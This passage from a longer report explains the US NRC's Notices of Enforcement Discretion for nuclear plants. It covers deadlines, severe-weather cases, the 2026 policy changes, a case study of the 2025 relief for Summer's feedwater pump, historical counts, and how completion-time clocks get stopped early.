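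After an approval, the resident inspector begins a follow-up inspection, and the project manager reports the decision in a daily note to the Commission.

### Letters, early termination and expiry

The licensee must submit its oral request in writing within two working days, whether or not the NRC granted it. The NRC then has two working days to reply. Appendix F counts the licensee's two days from the oral request in one place and from the NRC's decision in another, but the deadlines differ only if the staff don't decide on the day of the request.

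If the call takes place on the evening of Wednesday 3 June, the written request is due by Friday and the NRC's reply by the following Tuesday, 9 June. The 72 hours of discretion end on Sunday, so the NRC's letter could appear two days after the discretion has ended. The process has no public comment stage. The public record consists of the licensee's request and the NRC's letter, which the NRC publishes.

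The letter must explain the decision without relying on other documents. It must list when the licensee first raised the problem, when the NRC granted the request, when the discretion ends, and which criteria the licensee met. The staff also record whether the written request matches what the licensee said on the call, and name the main people who took part in the decision.

The NRC may end a NOED early for any reason, and must end it if new information no longer supports it. A division director can notify the licensee orally. The licensee must then begin the actions that its specifications require, and has 6 hours to tell the NRC how it plans to return to compliance. If an inspector at the invented plant found on Friday that diesel 2's oil line was also partly blocked, the argument under point 3 and the low risk estimate would no longer hold.

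Appendix F allows an extension only when the NOED is giving the NRC time to review an amendment and the review takes longer than expected. The NRC must grant the extension before the NOED expires and document why the request still meets the criteria. A repair delay does not qualify by itself. If diesel 1 is still out of service at 08:00 on Sunday and no amendment is pending, the licensee must again comply with its specifications. Condition G of the template would presumably require the plant to reach Mode 3 by 14:00 and Mode 4 by 20:00.

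A licensee that expects a long repair should therefore request a NOED for a few days while it applies for an emergency amendment to cover the rest of the repair. But a NOED does not guarantee the amendment. If the NRC has not issued the amendment when the discretion expires, the plant must comply, even if the staff are still reviewing the application.

The two sides also discuss whether the licensee should apply for a permanent change afterwards, for instance because its completion time is shorter than the current standard. The NRC cannot make its decision depend on this. If they disagree, the NRC's letter must record the disagreement and include a warning that the agency may refuse a later request over the same problem. The NRC's plain-language guide, *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, describes the violations these notices are meant for as "temporary and nonrecurring".

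### Severe weather

When a region is short of electricity during a hurricane or an extreme cold spell, shutting down a large plant may leave hospitals and homes without power, and people may be harmed by the loss of heating or cooling. The NRC can then weigh that harm against the risk of keeping the reactor running.

The licensee cannot declare such an emergency itself. A government body or a responsible independent one, such as a regional power authority, must determine that problems in delivering power, together with possible harm to the public, amount to an emergency. The licensee then has to answer the eight ordinary points and provide five more pieces of information:

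- the name and telephone number of the official who made the determination, so that the NRC can check it;
- the nature of the emergency and its effects on emergency preparedness, access to the site, power supplies and the grid, including what others have done to relieve the shortage;
- what would happen at the plant if it complied with its licence;
- how the emergency affects the plant's own safety, including its supply of cooling water;
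- the harm to the public that enforcing the licence could cause.

The written request is due within three hours instead of two working days. The region makes the decision, but the staff must promptly inform the Commission.

The NRC describes the weighing as qualitative and provides no scale for comparing a small chance of a nuclear accident with a likely power cut. The effect on public health and safety must not be "unacceptable", a standard that seems looser than the ordinary test of a minimal increase in risk but applies in addition to it. According to the checklist, a licensee must satisfy all eight ordinary points, including the minimal-increase test (point 7), before the staff turn to the additional ones.

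The conflict matters because the storm that makes a plant's output valuable can also threaten its grid connection, which makes the diesels more important. Suppose a storm raises the added risk of running with one diesel to 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, the figure used earlier for a plant with an unreliable grid. Three more days would then add 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the guidance value. The licensee would fail the numerical test in point 7, and the staff would never get to consider the harm from lost power. The licensee's best chance of approval would be the qualitative option in point 7. A manager who grants such a request should say plainly that the reactor's risk will rise and that the harm from a power cut is the reason for accepting it.

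### What changed in 2026

Section 3.8 of the Enforcement Policy now covers more facilities. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), the main change for NOEDs was to extend them to non-power production and utilization facilities, a class that includes research reactors. The staff invited public comment on most of the proposed Policy changes in December 2020. Dorman (2024), in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, asked the Commission to approve the revisions, and it did so in November 2025. The NRC (2026) put the revised Policy into effect on 27 February, but its summary of the changes does not mention NOEDs.

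Revision 13 of the manual followed on 27 July. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists an update to the NOED guidance in Part I, section 3.12, which brings it into line with the Policy and clarifies the position of plants in decommissioning. It also removes references to gaseous diffusion plants, a type of uranium enrichment plant that no longer operates in the United States.

The list includes no change to Appendix F. In May, NRC's *Information Collection* (2026), a notice about the paperwork for requests, still referred licensees to the December 2023 text for instructions. The eight points, the risk values and the two-day deadlines therefore appear to remain in force for operating power reactors.

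Appendix F is now less consistent with the rules around it. It excludes plants that have permanently removed their fuel, so a licensee in decommissioning should start from section 3.12 instead. Its risk values come from models of power reactors, so a research reactor licensee would probably have to argue its case qualitatively. Staff are also told to use a tracking system that the agency replaced in revision 12, according to NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2025).

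Above a certain length of request, a licensee must give a special justification for not obtaining an emergency amendment within that time, and Appendix F still seems to be inconsistent about the threshold as well. It is five days in the entry criteria, the general discussion of requests and the checklist, but 72 hours in point 5. Revision 13 settles how to count the five days. "Days" in the manual now means calendar days unless the text states otherwise, so weekends count and the five-day threshold is 120 hours.

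The inconsistency affects requests for between 72 and 120 hours. The invented plant's request for 72 hours needs no special justification under either figure, but a request for 96 hours would need it under point 5 and not under the checklist. The NRC calls these periods guidelines, not absolute limits, and point 1 already requires every licensee to explain why an amendment will not work. A licensee that wants more than 72 hours can avoid the problem by including the extra justification.

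## Following one request from equipment failure to enforcement

On 19 November 2025 the NRC confirmed a Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Unit 1 of the Virgil C. Summer plant, a pressurized-water reactor in Jenkinsville, South Carolina. On 2 March 2026 it cited the licensee, Dominion Energy South Carolina, for failing to maintain one of the plant's emergency pumps properly. The dates and case numbers indicate that the November notice probably gave the plant time to repair the same pump, but that the March citation was for a different failure, three months earlier.

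### Linking the notice to the pump

Emergency feedwater pumps refill the steam generators when the normal supply stops, so that steam can keep carrying heat away from the reactor. Summer has two pumps driven by electric motors and a third driven by a steam turbine, so the third can run when the plant has lost AC power. Under the plant's specification, as given in the NRC's *Emergency Feedwater System* (1992), the licensee has 72 hours to restore one broken pump in Modes 1 to 3. If the pump is still broken after that, the licensee has 6 hours to reach hot standby and 6 more to reach hot shutdown.

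At 01:43 on Wednesday 12 November 2025, the turbine-driven pump started up for its quarterly test, ran too fast and shut itself off, according to Dominion Energy South Carolina's *Response to Apparent Violation* (2026). If the 1992 wording still applied and the operators declared the pump inoperable at once, the 72 hours ended at 01:43 on Saturday. The pump became operable again on Sunday 16 November.

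The entry for Summer in the NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* gives only a date, a case number (EAF-RII-2025-0197) and the plant's name, with no equipment or hours. The date appears to be that of the NRC's letter, not of the call on which the NRC granted the request. The list dates Summer's 2003 notice 11 February, which is the date of the NRC's letter, *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for South Carolina Electric & Gas Company* (2003).

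If the licensee sent its written request and the NRC replied within their deadlines of two working days each, the call took place no earlier than Thursday 13 November. This is consistent with the clock running out early on Saturday.

The repair record also suggests that the plant did not shut down. Without relief, it had to reach hot shutdown by 13:43 on Saturday, which would have left the coolant below 350°F and little steam pressure. But the crew ran the turbine at its normal 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) at 16:55 that day and twice more on Sunday, which would have been difficult with so little steam.

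The pump is the most likely reason for the relief, because the plant would have needed a notice to stay at power beyond Saturday morning without the pump. But other equipment could have failed in the same week, and Dominion's covering letter about the pump does not mention a notice.

### Four days of repairs

A governor controls the turbine's speed by moving a valve in the steam line through a set of mechanical links. The valve is fully open when the turbine starts and has to close quickly as the speed rises, or the turbine reaches about 5,060 rpm and trips.

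| Time | Event | Hours since the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 01:43 | Pump trips in its quarterly test | 0 |
| Wednesday 18:28 | Pump trips again, before any repair | 17 |
| Friday 09:42 | Pump runs normally after mechanics smooth the worn links | 56 |
| Friday 12:04 | Pump trips in the formal test | 58 |
| Friday 17:22 | Pump trips again | 64 |
| Friday 22:57 | Pump runs normally after an adjustment to the governor | 69 |
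| Saturday 01:43 | The 72 hours end | 72 |
| Saturday 07:43 | Deadline for hot standby without relief | 78 |
| Saturday 16:55 | Pump runs normally with a spare governor | 87 |
| Sunday 15:23 | Pump passes its last test with rebuilt links | 110 |

The run on Friday morning misled the crew. They had started the pump slowly less than an hour before, so the governor's oil was still warm and flowed easily. When they waited the two hours that the formal test requires, the pump tripped. The crew now had less than 14 hours left, and the need for relief probably became clear at this point.

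The diagnosis was still changing at that point. The crew had found friction in the links after Wednesday's runs but had no spare parts for them, so mechanics smoothed the old surfaces. The crew then suspected a needle valve in the governor, which was open less than the procedure recommended. Adjusting it produced a good start with under three hours left, but early on Saturday they found that the turbine's speed still swung at lower settings. They replaced the governor that day and rebuilt the links with new parts overnight.

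This sequence supports granting relief. If the licensee had avoided a shutdown by declaring the pump operable after it started successfully on Friday night, the plant would have kept running with a governor that still did not control the turbine properly.

### Testing the request against the criteria

The request easily meets the condition that there be too little time for an amendment. By Friday noon Summer had little more than half a day left, and the quicker of Palo Verde's two emergency amendments took two days. The NRC had also only just returned to normal staffing, since a 43-day lapse in federal funding ended the day the pump failed (*Virgil C. Summer*, the NRC's inspection report for July to September 2025).

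Checking for a shared fault was simpler than for a diesel generator, because the two motor-driven pumps have no steam turbine, governor or governor linkage, so the same defect could not disable them. But the turbine-driven pump matters most when the grid and both diesels have failed, because the motor-driven pumps then have no power. Useful compensatory measures would therefore have protected the diesels and the switchyard as well as the other two pumps.

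The licensee's written request and the NRC's letter of 19 November should give the agreed measures, the hours requested and granted, and both parties' risk estimates. Neither the NRC's list nor Dominion's covering letter includes these details. The repair times show that the plant needed about 38 hours of relief, counted from the end of the 72 hours to the last test.

For 38 hours, the guidance value of 5 × 10⁻⁷ allows the core damage frequency to rise by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, six times the typical frequency for a US reactor. The NRC later gave the November failure a preliminary grade of White, which corresponds to an added risk of 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and gives a rough idea of the actual rise. The pump had last worked on 14 October, 29 days before the failed test. If the NRC based the grade on those 29 days, the same rate over 38 hours gives an added risk of between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 ×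 10⁻⁷, which is within the guidance.

That estimate is uncertain. Analysts often count only half the period when they do not know when equipment stopped working, and this would double both figures and could put the upper one over the guidance value. But compensatory measures would have lowered the risk during the relief.

The case is weakest on whether the licensee could reasonably have avoided the need for discretion. The pump had also failed its quarterly tests in March and August, so it failed three of four in 2025. MPR Associates, an engineering firm working for Dominion, reviewed the failures and found a separate cause for each: a cover left on an air line, a worn nut in the device that shuts the turbine down, and the binding links. Separate causes make a single hidden defect less likely, but they also suggest that the licensee was not looking after the pump's smaller parts.

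The NRC could not have known all of this during the call, but it knew about the August failure because its inspectors had finished reviewing the governor and the trip device on 28 August. Its guidance on declining equipment was therefore relevant. Although Dominion could not have applied for an amendment to cover a fault it had not found, it could have inspected the rest of the pump after two failures, and the staff had good reason to ask whether it had.

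### Inspection and enforcement after a notice

After the NRC grants relief from a completion time, inspectors follow up under a procedure for events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion. They check whether the licensee's statements on the call were accurate and whether it carried out its compensatory measures and restored compliance in time. They also look into why the equipment failed. If they need more information to decide whether the failure involved a violation, they can record an unresolved item, which stays open until they reach a decision.

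The reports still due include a licensee event report. Under 10 CFR 50.73, the licensee must send one to the NRC within 60 days of discovering certain problems, including operation that the technical specifications prohibit. Operating past a completion time under a NOED is normally reportable because the specifications prohibit it.

Equipment can fail without anyone being at fault. In its report for July to September 2025, the NRC closed a report about a diesel generator at Summer that had started automatically. It found no violation because the licensee could not reasonably have foreseen or corrected the cause. In the same quarterly report, it treated the pump's August failure as an apparent violation because the licensee had not properly planned and carried out maintenance on the trip device.

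The NRC then does a significance determination for an apparent violation. It estimates how much the licensee's failing added to the plant's risk and assigns a color, from Green through White and Yellow to Red. If the preliminary color is above Green, the licensee can submit further information before the final decision. A Green violation usually ends without a formal citation. A White one normally brings a notice of violation and an extra inspection.

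The NRC therefore decides on relief by judging whether the plant can safely run for a few more days, and assigns blame by judging how the licensee maintained the equipment over the preceding years. Because these judgments are separate, a licensee can report a problem and ask for help without first settling whether it was at fault, and the NRC can grant relief without giving up its right to cite the cause.

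### The August and November findings

At Summer the two pump failures are easy to confuse, because the NRC gave the apparent violations almost the same title. Their case numbers show that they are separate:

| | August failure | November failure |
|---|---|---|
| Date of failed test | 19 August 2025 | 12 November 2025 |
| Part at fault | Worn nut in the overspeed trip device | Binding links between governor and valve |
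| Discretion on the NRC's list | None | Probably the notice of 19 November |
| Enforcement case | EAF-RII-2025-0235 | EAF-RII-2026-0008 |
| Preliminary stage | Apparent violation, 16 December 2025 | Preliminary White, 31 March 2026 |
| Final grade | White, 2 March 2026 | Probably White, 29 June 2026 |

The citation in the NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) carries the August case number, so it was not for the failure that probably led to the relief. The two failures are connected because the maintenance programme neglected both parts.

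The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Plant* (2026), a follow-up inspection report, describes how this happened. The recurring overhaul of the pump did not include the trip device, which the licensee had not refurbished since 2006. The licensee missed chances to notice this during an overhaul in 2011, in a 2014 review of an NRC information notice, and after an unintended trip in March 2025. It missed the last chance because staff gave the trip too low a priority. The overhaul also left out other parts of the pump, which the licensee was examining separately. The inspector accepted the corrective actions, and the NRC closed the August finding in June 2026.

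Summer remained under increased oversight because of the White finding of 29 June. The inspection report does not describe that finding, but the finding is very probably the final grade for the November failure, because the NRC issued it 90 days after the preliminary grade. The NRC (2026) had concluded in a public meeting announcement that Summer operated safely in 2025.

### Whether the broken pump would have worked

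Dominion accepted that it had not maintained the links properly but argued that the finding should be Green, because the pump would have worked in a real emergency. In the test, the pump sends about 300 gallons a minute back to its supply tank. In an emergency it would push about 630 gallons a minute into the steam generators, which takes about 35% more power at normal speed. The heavier load slows the turbine's acceleration and gives a sticking valve more time to close. Using a computer model, MPR calculated that the turbine's peak speed in an emergency would be about 400 rpm below its trip speed.

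The pump's record gives this argument some support. The pump had injected water on 14 October, when operators shut the reactor down because of an electrical fire, and nobody had worked on it between then and the failed test. However, the plant's computer lost most of the data from the October start. The remaining readings were 10 seconds apart, too coarse to show how close the turbine came to tripping.

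The NRC had objected that nobody could characterize how the links would stick as the valve began to move. Dominion replied that the behavior was repeatable, because the water pressure at the pump's inlet followed a similar pattern in the first two test runs. Two runs are a small sample, and the pump tripped in both. Dominion also relied on a model of an emergency start, which the plant had no detailed data to check. If the June finding concerns this failure, the NRC was not persuaded.

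Dominion's claim is consistent with its having declared the pump inoperable. Operators have to act on a failed test immediately, whereas a significance determination is an estimate, made months later, of how likely the equipment was to fail when needed. Still, a licensee has a reason to emphasize the low risk both times, since a low estimate helps it obtain relief and later avoid a White finding.

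### What the NRC's letter could not show

A reader should be able to learn from the 19 November letter how long the relief lasted and why the staff agreed to it. The letter was too early to include the most important facts about the cause. The NRC had not yet published its apparent violation over the August failure, and the preliminary grade for the November failure came four months later.

The letter's account of risk would also cover only the 38 hours of relief. The pump may already have been unable to start for weeks before the failed test, up to 18 times as long as the relief, but that time does not count towards the 72 hours or the 38 hours. The crew had no reason to take precautions during those weeks because they believed the pump worked.

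A reader also could not tell how thoroughly the licensee had repaired the pump. It became operable again on 16 November with a new governor and rebuilt links, but the overspeed trip assembly that had failed in August stayed in service until March 2026.

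## How often discretion has been used, and what the counts show

The NRC's public list of Notices of Enforcement Discretion, which begins in 2000, has 132 entries for power reactors, including the notice for Summer. An older internal list has 132 entries for 1992 and 1993 alone. The NRC grants this kind of relief far less often than it used to, and most of the decline came before the public list began.

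### From waivers to notices

The practice goes back at least to July 1985, when NRC staff wrote internal guidance for cases in which complying with a specification would disrupt a plant or delay a startup for no good reason. They called the relief a Temporary Waiver of Compliance. On 17 March 1993 the Commission moved the rules into its published Enforcement Policy and gave the relief its present name.

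Lieberman (1993), director of the NRC's Office of Enforcement, explained the change to the regional offices in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum*. He thought the most important part was that the NRC would now normally take action over any violation that had led to a request for discretion. He did not want licensees to routinely use discretion instead of complying with the licence or amending it. The Commission also expected its staff to grant notices infrequently.

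That did not happen at first. Zimmerman (1994), in *Listing of Cases Where Enforcement Discretion Exercised Since January 1, 1990*, recorded 313 cases:

| Period | Notices |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 89 |
| 1991 | 71 |
| 1992 | 71 |
| 1993 | 61 |
| 1994, to 16 March | 21 |

In the 12 months before the new policy took effect, the NRC granted 74 notices. In the 12 months after, it granted 70.

These figures are not quite comparable with later ones. Eleven entries, eight of them from 1990, are for Rancho Seco, Shoreham and Fort St. Vrain, three plants that had already closed for good. The NRC later excluded such plants. A few other entries concern regulations, which a NOED can no longer cover. Even without the closed plants, the average for 1990 to 1993 is about 70 entries a year, at a time when the country had roughly 110 reactors.

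Zimmerman gave each case a short title, and 11 of the 61 titles from 1993 mention a test or a surveillance requirement. Most of the others name a piece of equipment, such as a leaking pump casing or a battery charger. In February 1994, a regional office granted relief to Point Beach, a two-reactor plant in Wisconsin, under the title "All EDGs inoperable". EDGs are emergency diesel generators. The current Westinghouse template allows two hours with both of a plant's diesels out of service.

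### The 1994 review and Generic Issue 180

In May 1994 the NRC found that its staff were applying the policy inconsistently. It set up a review team, and its Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, separately checked whether the staff had followed the nontechnical parts of the procedure. The NRC (1995) told licensees in Administrative Letter 95-05 that the staff had generally followed their procedures and that their decisions had "sound technical and safety bases". The agency kept the policy unchanged but rewrote the guidance.

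The NRC also listed the matter among its generic safety issues. According to the NRC's *Issue 180*, the staff proposed the issue in February 1996. In June they classed it as a licensing issue because the work only clarified existing requirements, and they treated the November 1995 guidance as the solution.

Neither the letter nor the catalogue entry gives a figure for the risk that the notices added. The analysts at least compared core-melt frequencies in Issue 59, on shutdowns with broken equipment. The finding on risk for the notices was qualitative, and it came from NRC staff judging their colleagues' decisions. The Inspector General's review did not cover the technical side.

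If each of the 73 notices a year from 1990 to 1993 had added 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the chance of core damage, the guidance value in use today, the average increase across 110 reactors would have been about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. That is less than 2% of the typical US core damage frequency. The actual figure could have been much higher, because the 1995 guidance contained no numerical limit and the staff did not total the risk. The number of notices is a weak guide to the risk they add, since a single notice that added 1 × 10⁻⁵ would add as much risk as 20 at the guidance value.

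### How the guidance tightened

Under the 1995 guidance, a regional office could grant a notice for a short problem, normally up to 14 days, and headquarters handled cases in which a licence amendment would follow. The staff were to examine closely any request that arose from missed tests or poor planning, such as not having a necessary repair part. Summer's crew had no spare parts for the worn links in November 2025. The staff could also refuse a licensee that had not adopted the available improvements to its specifications. They expected those improvements to reduce the need for notices.

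The NRC revised the letter twice in 1999. The second revision (NRC, 1999) required at least a qualitative risk assessment based on the plant's PRA. It also let the staff use a NOED when severe weather made a plant's output necessary for public safety. Under the 1995 guidance, such cases had gone to the Commission or a senior official outside the NOED process. In 2001 the NRC replaced the letter with guidance that distinguished more clearly between regular and severe-weather notices.

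A larger rewrite followed in December 2004. The numerical limits probably date from about then, because the NRC cites a staff memo from that month proposing risk guidance for judging requests. In October, the staff had also asked the Commission to change who was responsible for granting notices.

In March 2013 the NRC turned the guidance into Manual Chapter 0410 of its inspection manual, which contained the risk values that still apply. The staff were to refuse a request that failed any point on the chapter's 18-point checklist. Compensatory measures had to achieve at least two of three aims: preventing an initiating event, keeping the remaining equipment reliable, or making recovery more certain. The licensee also had to apply for a licence amendment within four working days of the oral approval, unless the staff had agreed beforehand that it need not.

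By March 2019 the procedure had moved to Appendix F of the NRC's Enforcement Manual, where it remains. The NRC now estimates that the paperwork for a request takes a licensee 150 hours, up from 40 in 1993.

### The public list since 2000

The NRC's entries by year, without a group of 54 that the NRC made for individuals in 2002, are as follows:

| Year | Entries | Year | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
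| 2000 | 17 | 2013 | 5 |
| 2001 | 12 | 2014 | 11 |
| 2002 | 12 | 2015 | 2 |
| 2003 | 20 | 2016 | 2 |
| 2004 | 2 | 2017 | 2 |
| 2005 | 3 | 2018 | 2 |
| 2006 | 5 | 2019 | 0 |
| 2007 | 2 | 2020 | 1 |
| 2008 | 4 | 2021 | 2 |
| 2009 | 2 | 2022 | 4 |
| 2010 | 1 | 2023 | 2 |
| 2011 | 6 | 2024 | 5 |
| 2012 | 6 | 2025 | 2 |

The total of 132 includes two refusals and one extension, for the Turkey Point plant in Florida in 2014. The average was about 15 a year from 2000 to 2003 and has been a little over three since then. In 2023 the NRC told the government's budget office that it expected four requests a year. In April 2026 the list had no entry for 2026, but the NRC had last updated it in December 2025, so it could have been missing a notice from early that year.

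The 54 entries left out name people who worked at the Dresden plant in Illinois. The NRC dated 47 of them 10 July 2002 and the other seven 17 July, and gave no reason for any. Reactor operators hold their own personal licences, so one problem, such as an overdue requirement, probably affected all of Dresden's licensed operators at once. The NRC now bars NOEDs for operators' licences, so this should not happen again.

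The number of entries can differ from the number of reactors or problems. Three entries from October 2001 have the same date and probably concern one problem. They cover two reactors at Byron and one at Braidwood, which had the same owner. In 2017 the NRC made one entry for all three reactors at Browns Ferry. A difference of one or two entries between years therefore means little.

Summer heat may explain the bigger peaks, in 2012 and 2014. All six entries for 2012 fall between 12 July and 23 August, and seven of the 11 for 2014 fall between 12 July and 31 August. In its 1995 guidance, the NRC used the example of a heat wave that makes a plant's cooling lake too warm. The NRC's list does not give causes, so confirming that heat was the cause would require checking the individual letters.

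### What the list leaves out

The NRC has marked only two entries as denied, one for Farley, in Alabama, in July 2012 and one for Wolf Creek, in Kansas, in October 2013. That is 1.5% of the decisions on the list, but it does not measure how strict the staff are, because a licensee that expects a refusal can drop the matter during the informal talks, which leave no public record.

Under the 2013 manual chapter, the NRC was supposed to number each formal request and write a decision letter, even if it refused the request or the licensee withdrew it. Five numbers are missing from the sequences on the list, two from 2002 and one each from 2003, 2011 and 2012. These could be withdrawn requests. They could also be clerical errors, because the NRC used at least two other numbers twice. Since 2020 the notices have shared a number series with other enforcement cases, so gaps can no longer be used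 to find missing requests.

The list omits other forms of relief, such as emergency amendments. Two of these let Palo Verde run for 57 days without a diesel generator. The list also omits cases in which the NRC tells its inspectors not to cite a whole class of violations. *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum 2026-001* (Groom, 2026) did this in July for certain breaches of the fire-protection and reporting rules that involve circuit breakers and similar devices. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024, the agency used this type of discretion 16 times in 2023 and twice in 2024, both times in cases concerning the security of radioactive material.

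### Five notices from 2024

The same annual report describes each of the five notices from 2024, all of which the NRC granted:

| Plant | Equipment at issue | Relief requested |
|---|---|---|
| Seabrook | Transformer for power from the grid | 27 days, on top of 72 hours |
| Diablo Canyon 2 | Fan that cools a diesel generator's room | 24 hours |
| Cooper | Limit switches that help trigger an automatic shutdown | 7 days, to process an emergency amendment |
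| Wolf Creek | Actuator on the steam-driven feedwater pump | 36 hours, on top of 72 |
| FitzPatrick | Rod worth minimizer, which guards against moving control rods in an unsafe order | One extra startup |

Wolf Creek's request was similar to Summer's a year later in both pump type and time needed. FitzPatrick's specification limited the number of startups, not hours. The plant's licensee never used the notice, so an entry on the list does not prove that a plant operated outside its licence.

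Seabrook's 27-day notice was almost twice as long as the 14 days that a regional office could normally grant in the 1990s. Today, a licensee must specially justify not having an emergency amendment if the period exceeds five days. Palo Verde got each of its emergency amendments within a week, so an amendment might have covered most of Seabrook's period. The NRC's summary does not explain why Seabrook needed such a long notice.

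None of the five requests was for an overdue test, whereas about a fifth of the titles in 1993 concerned tests. But the sample is too small to prove a change. If a fifth of all notices still concerned tests, a group of five would contain none about a third of the time.

### Repeat users

Wolf Creek has nine entries, more than any other plant: one each in 2007, 2008 and 2011, three in 2013 including the refusal, and one each in 2014, 2020 and 2024. Palisades, Catawba and D.C. Cook have six each. The 132 entries name 56 of the country's roughly 65 sites, and the average across all 65 is two. If the entries were spread randomly across the 65 sites, the chance that at least one site would have nine or more is about 2%. Wolf Creek also has only one reactor, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

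Poor maintenance may be one reason for Wolf Creek's nine letters, but a plant may also have shorter completion times than its peers or a design with less spare equipment. Callaway, in Missouri, shares Wolf Creek's basic design and has five entries, so the design or the specifications may be part of the cause. An assessment of Wolf Creek would have to compare the causes in its letters. The NRC's 2013 chapter supports this comparison because it required a licensee to describe similar past events and its last request. The staff could also treat a repeat of the same problem as a sign of inadequate corrective action.

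A plant can go from using discretion often to using it rarely. WNP-2, a single reactor in Washington State now called Columbia, had 12 entries from 1990 to 1993. It has had two since 2000, the later one in 2003.

### Why the numbers fell

The NRC's list does not explain the largest drop, from 61 notices in 1993 to 17 entries in 2000. The 1993 policy had little effect in its first year, so the 1994 review and the 1995 guidance are more likely explanations. The improved specifications may also have contributed, because they contained fewer requirements to breach. Each fits the timing, but there are no annual counts for the years between to show which came first.

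The fall from 20 entries in 2003 to 2 in 2004 is too large to be chance, and plant closures cannot explain it. The US had 104 reactors in 2003 and has 94 now, so at a constant rate per reactor the average of 15 entries a year would have dropped only to about 14.

Stricter written guidance came too late to cause the drop in numbers. The NRC issued its rewritten guidance in December 2004, and both entries for that year are from the spring. The staff may have become stricter before they changed the text, but there is no direct evidence of that. The new guidance may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards. But the manual chapter of March 2013 had no immediate effect, as the following year had the most entries since 2003.

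A change in who granted the notices explains only a small part of the drop from 2003 to 2004. Among the notices from 2000 to 2004, a series of 24 have a 6 in their numbers where the region's number should be. Headquarters probably issued these, since they cover plants all over the country, and the series ends in March 2004. But notices from headquarters fell only from four in 2003 to one in 2004, while those from the regions fell from 16 to one.

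The NRC also loosened some rules, which gave licensees fewer reasons to request discretion. In 2001 it offered them much more time to make up a missed test, and in 2003 it approved the risk-assessment route for starting up with equipment out of service. The second change fits the timing better, but a 90% fall in a single year seems too fast for it to explain, because licensees adopt such changes one plant at a time. The letters from 2000 to 2003 would show how many requests concerned startups or missed tests.

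Longer completion times could also reduce requests. In recent cases, Seabrook, Wolf Creek and Summer all asked for relief from a 72-hour limit. But Palo Verde had ten entries from 1990 to 1993 and none from 2000 to 2006, when it still had only 72 hours to repair a diesel. It received a longer limit in December 2006, too late to explain the fall.

The best evidence for risk-informed completion times (RICTs) comes from South Texas, the first plant to use them. It had four entries from 2001 to 2006 and has had none since the NRC approved its programme in 2007. Entries for all other plants went from 69 in 2000–2007 to 59 in 2008–2025. If South Texas had followed the same trend, it would have been expected to have three or four more, with about a one in 30 chance of none. But this is only one plant, and its programme began three years after the national fall. Entries also did not drop again when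 the NRC opened the programmes to many more plants in 2018. There were two a year from 2015 to 2018 and slightly more from 2019 to 2025.

Emergency amendments may have replaced some notices of enforcement discretion, because the NRC tells its staff to prefer amendments. Palo Verde's emergency amendments are a clear example, but one plant does not establish a trend. The NRC publishes the amendments it issues, so someone could count the emergency ones by year and compare them with the notices.

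Better maintenance is a plausible explanation but harder to test, because the list omits both plants whose diesels never break and plants that shut down on time without asking for relief. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know how often licensees reached the end of a completion time and what they did next.

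## How time limits are weakened, and how that shows

The NRC's list of notices covers cases in which a licensee asked for more time. Operators can also weaken a time limit without asking, by stopping the clock too early or never starting it. Licensees may use the allowed time for planned work, or ask again for relief because of a weakness they have not fixed. The NRC may also accept a breach without setting a deadline.

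### Clocks that start late or stop early

Operators judge when a completion time starts and stops, and they can be wrong. At the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, operators stopped one while the equipment was still broken.

According to the NRC's *Comanche Peak Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 2* (2026), a safety chiller shut itself off on the evening of 14 August 2025 because its refrigerant pressure was too low. The chiller helps cool the rooms containing pumps and other safety equipment. Its failure put the plant in a Condition that gave the licensee, Vistra, 72 hours to restore it. Mechanics tightened a valve's packing and a loose pipe cap, recharged the refrigerant and declared the chiller operable the next day. On 23 August the crew saw the same symptoms. They shut the chiller down almost 24 hours later and entered the Condition a second time. This time they ran a full leak test and found a leaking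 copper fitting, which Vistra later concluded had also caused the first failure.

| Period in August 2025 | Hours | Status at the time | Status in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14th, 21:45, to 15th, 11:51 | 14 | Inoperable | Inoperable |
| 15th, 11:51, to 24th, 16:00 | 220 | Operable | Inoperable |
| 24th, 16:00, to 27th, 01:38 | 58 | Inoperable | Inoperable |

(The inspection report puts the return to service at 11:51 p.m. on the 15th. Vistra's timeline has it in the morning, which is the only time that fits the NRC's own figure of 278 hours for the last two periods.)

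Neither recorded outage exceeded 72 hours, but the actual outage lasted 292 hours. If the clock had kept running, the reactor would have had to reach Mode 3 by 03:45 on 18 August. It stayed at power for almost nine days after that.

The inspectors found that the first work order did not record how the mechanics had looked for the leak. The parts the mechanics tightened were on the side of the chiller that runs under vacuum, and the inspectors concluded that those parts could not reasonably account for the refrigerant lost. The clearest sign that the allowed outage time clock was stopped too early is a repair record without a convincing cause, followed within days by the same symptom. This evidence normally becomes public through a licensee event report.

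At a public conference on 19 May, Vistra accepted the failure but disputed its importance, according to the NRC's summary (2026). The NRC had graded the finding as preliminary White. Vistra argued for Green because its engineers had calculated that the motor-driven feedwater pump in one of the affected rooms would run for 24 hours without room cooling. Their calculation left out the cooling from opening the doors, so it probably overstated the temperature.

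That is a reasonable argument about risk, since the plant's PRA only requires equipment to run for 24 hours, but it would not have justified stopping the clock, because the design basis requires 30 days. The NRC said in its letter of 10 April it intended to reach a final grade within 90 days.

In January 2025 the NRC also cited the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, at the same White level as Comanche Peak, for failing to promptly identify and correct a fault that left a diesel generator inoperable.

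A fault that only a test can reveal, as may have happened with Summer's pump, is harder to deal with. If a diesel is tested monthly and fails at a random moment, it will have been broken for about 15 days on average when the crew finds out. At the invented plant, those 15 days would add about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, five times as much as the 72 hours allowed for repair. The interval between tests can therefore matter more than the completion time.

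### Entering a Condition on purpose

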